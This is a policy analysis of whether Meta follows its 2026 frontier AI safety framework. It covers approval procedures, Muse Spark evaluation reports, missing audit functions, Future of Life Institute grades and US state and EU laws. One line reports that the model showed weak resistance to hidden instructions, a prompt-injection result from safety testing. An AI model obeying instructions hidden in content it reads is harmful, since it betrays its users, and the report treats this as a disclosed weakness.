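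| Consult the relevant teams and approve each deployment | Chief AI Officer or Director | A dated approval and any objections | Not verifiable |
| Give the Director enough staff, money and computing power | Chief AI Officer | Budgets and refused requests | Not verifiable |
| Publish a preparedness report for each frontier release | Director | The report, and a list of the releases Meta counts as frontier AI | Partly verifiable |
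| Include results for comparable models in the reports | Director | The results | Verifiable |
| Publish a "model spec" on how Meta intends its models to behave | No post named | The document | Verifiable |
| Review the framework at least once a year | Director, who handles updates | A new version, or a note that nothing needed changing | Partly verifiable |
| Summarize the risks of internal use for the authorities, as appropriate | Director | The summary | Not verifiable |
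| Put new launches through the company-wide risk review | Risk Review staff, software and product teams | A record for each launch | Not verifiable |
| Review risk management periodically | Internal governance function | Its findings | Not verifiable |
| Oversee product and regulatory compliance | Board of directors | Board papers and minutes | Not verifiable |
| Protect employees who report breaches | Governance function and both officers, who receive the reports | The written procedure, and what happened to people who used it | Partly verifiable |

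Outsiders can most easily check whether Meta published something. The critics worry about whether the right people made a decision in the right order, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to check.

Meta could easily fix part of this by stating in each report the date of the approval, the job title of the officer who gave it, and whether the other officer or any department objected. Unlike the details of Meta's safeguards, an approval date wouldn't help an attacker.

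A published report is weak evidence that Meta followed its approval procedure, because Meta would probably publish one either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider is 80% confident that Meta followed the procedure for a model. Suppose also that Meta has a 95% chance of publishing a report if it followed the procedure and an 85% chance if it quietly skipped a step. Seeing the report should then raise the outsider's confidence only to about 82%.

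Now suppose an auditor reads the internal records. She gives Meta a clean result 95% of the time if it followed the procedure, but only 30% of the time if it skipped a step. A clean result would raise the same outsider's confidence from 80% to about 93%.

### Checking the Muse Spark report

Outsiders can at least compare a report's contents with what Meta said its reports would contain. The first Muse Spark report does fairly well. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The report also compares the model with human experts and rival models, gives confidence intervals and outlines how Meta protects the weights. Meta included several unflattering results, such as the model's weak resistance to hidden instructions. This is good evidence that the staff did much of the testing the framework describes.

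In the framework, Meta promised that the report published "alongside" a release would document findings from early trials among a small share of users. The report mentions such a trial but gives no findings from it. It also came out 20 days after the release, which is a loose reading of "alongside".

Meta was quicker with its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, which is dated July 9, the same day that Fortune (2026) reported that developers could use the new version.

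However, the July report said less about governance. Meta had promised that its reports would "detail our internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment", but this one gave them a single paragraph that named neither officer. That seems unlikely to help anyone check an approval, though people can disagree about how much counts as detail.

Meta also seems to have been slow with the model spec. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found from evidence collected until 3 June that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. Meta evidently has something similar, because its staff tested Muse Spark against "an internal behavior specification". Meta set no deadline for publishing a spec, so the delay isn't a breach.

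The missing trial findings come closest to one. Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for Llama 4, because the 2025 framework didn't commit Meta to publishing a risk level.

### Who audits the reviewers?

Meta uses the "Lines of Defense" model, which is meant to ensure that the people who profit from a risk are not the only ones who judge it.

| Line | Usual job | Meta's bodies for frontier models |
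|---|---|---|
| First | Take the risk and manage it day to day | The developers and testers in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the Chief AI Officer |
| Second | Set standards and challenge the first line | The internal governance function, with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff |
| Third | Audit both and report to the board | None described in the framework |

The board of directors oversees all three lines. It relies on the third because managers have an incentive to tell directors that everything is under control.

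The Director of Alignment and Risk's title and duties suggest the second line, but the Director reports to the head of the first. This is like a bank's chief risk officer reporting to its head of trading. The governance function is a better candidate for the second line, though its periodic reviews may not include challenging individual models' risk ratings.

The third line, audit, is the clearest gap. Meta has an internal audit department, but the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the framework and recommended that Meta set one up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the institute summarizes it, also asks companies to appoint someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that they are handling the gravest risks adequately.

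The main argument for such an auditor is that she would have access that outsiders lack. She could compare the date of an approval with the date of the last required test, read the Director's messages about computing power, and ask testers in private whether anyone had pressed them to change a result. She could easily check most of the promises that outsiders cannot verify. She could also take complaints about the Chief AI Officer without passing them on to him.

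There are good objections to internal audits. Internal auditors are employees, and the public rarely sees what they find. They may know a lot about procedures but very little about biology, in which case they could confirm that a test took place but not that it was any good. Audits also take up the time of the people who run the tests. Still, auditors are trained to answer questions like whether Meta followed its own procedure.

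An auditor also needs a board that will act on bad news. The institute noted that Meta's framework does not specify what power the board has over deployment. The board's independence is limited too, because Zuckerberg chairs it and controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Other developers handle this differently, according to the same index. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of an internal safety group, but a board committee can reverse their decision. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Google DeepMind's framework names neither a decision-maker nor an audit function. Meta is therefore clearer than Google DeepMind about who decides, but it has no published equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's review.

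### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its summer 2026 index, it used public documents and a survey, which Meta completed, to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven specialists then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. The institute averaged the grades.

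Meta got a D+ overall, scoring 1.32 on a scale where an A is 4.0. It rose from sixth place to fourth, behind Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C). In the areas most relevant to whether it follows its framework, Meta got a C- for the safety framework and a D+ for governance and accountability.

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. This matters for whether Meta follows its framework because an employee who fears a lawsuit is less likely to report a skipped test. The grade doesn't cover how the two officers approved Muse Spark.

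The institute instead judged release authority under safety frameworks. Reviewers praised Meta's work on how people might misuse its models, but criticized the narrow range of risks it covers and called its thresholds "undisclosed". That last criticism is a little harsh, because Meta publishes some example limits, such as the one for dangerous biology questions, though it keeps other details private.

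The reviewers also counted Meta among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. The charge against Meta is fair, because its rule on when to stop developing a critical-risk model became vaguer in April.

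Meta's score has doubled since the first index. In that index, Meta got an F overall (0.65) and a D- for governance, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The institute has since added companies and changed some indicators, so the doubling is only a rough guide to how much Meta has improved.

None of these grades measures whether Meta follows its framework. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Meta could therefore have raised its grade by publishing a better framework without following it.

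Meta's most direct statement on the subject is in the survey. Asked how far it had carried out its framework, Meta apparently chose "substantially implemented", defined on the form as having most of the policies, processes and safeguards in operation. Meta was also asked which parts were unfinished and when they would be ready, but no list follows its answer. Google DeepMind claimed to have fully implemented its own framework.

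Meta therefore probably still had some unfulfilled promises in the spring of 2026. The new complaints procedure may have been one, since Meta was still developing it in April. Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether Meta has broken a promise or just hasn't finished carrying it out.

When the survey asked whether Meta had a plan to keep very advanced AI safe and under control, the company answered yes and linked to its framework. The reviewers were not persuaded and gave Meta an F for existential safety.

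SaferAI, another organization, rates how well AI companies manage risk. The ratings the institute lists among related work are from 2025, so they can't reflect the framework Meta published in April 2026.

### Laws and the White House accord

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Meta risked little more than embarrassment if it broke its safety framework. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Meta, but an investigation could reveal internal records.

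According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and which internal practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

SB 53 seems to have shaped Meta's text. The law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, and Meta uses almost the same words for its planned complaints procedure. Meta also promises regular updates to the person who complained, while the law requires them every month.

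It is harder to tell whether Meta broke the law by delaying its Muse Spark report by 20 days. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. But the law counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and Meta put Muse Spark under its own framework because of the model's capabilities, not the computing power used to train it. Even if the law applied, Meta might argue that its launch-day posts contained enough information to comply.

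Illinois's SB 315 goes further. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, including the requirement to have internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow accepted auditing standards. This would give Meta's frontier models something like the outside assessor that the FTC already requires for Meta's privacy program. Outsiders will learn only what the auditor or Meta publishes, and by 2028 the decisions on Muse Spark will be almost two years old.

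New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks and internal governance.

In the EU, the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice offers one way to comply. Signatories agree to base their release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable and to assign responsibility for overseeing those risks. They must also keep records of important decisions for at least 10 years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Such records could answer many of the questions about Meta's approvals. But Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so unless it has signed since, it must show that it complies with the Act another way.

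European rules require providers to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and this has already led to one outside check on Muse Spark. In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the document section of Meta's summary 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. These scores rate a description of training data, so they don't measure whether Meta followed its safety framework. They do show how quickly outsiders can test a company once a law makes it publish information in a standard format.

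There appears to be no public case in which a regulator has used any of these laws to test whether Meta followed its framework.

In September 2026 Meta also signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If Meta asked the auditor to check how it approves models, and let the board committee overrule the Chief AI Officer, it would fill the two largest gaps in its lines of defense well before the Illinois audits begin. But because the accord is voluntary, Meta could legally give the auditor a much narrower job.
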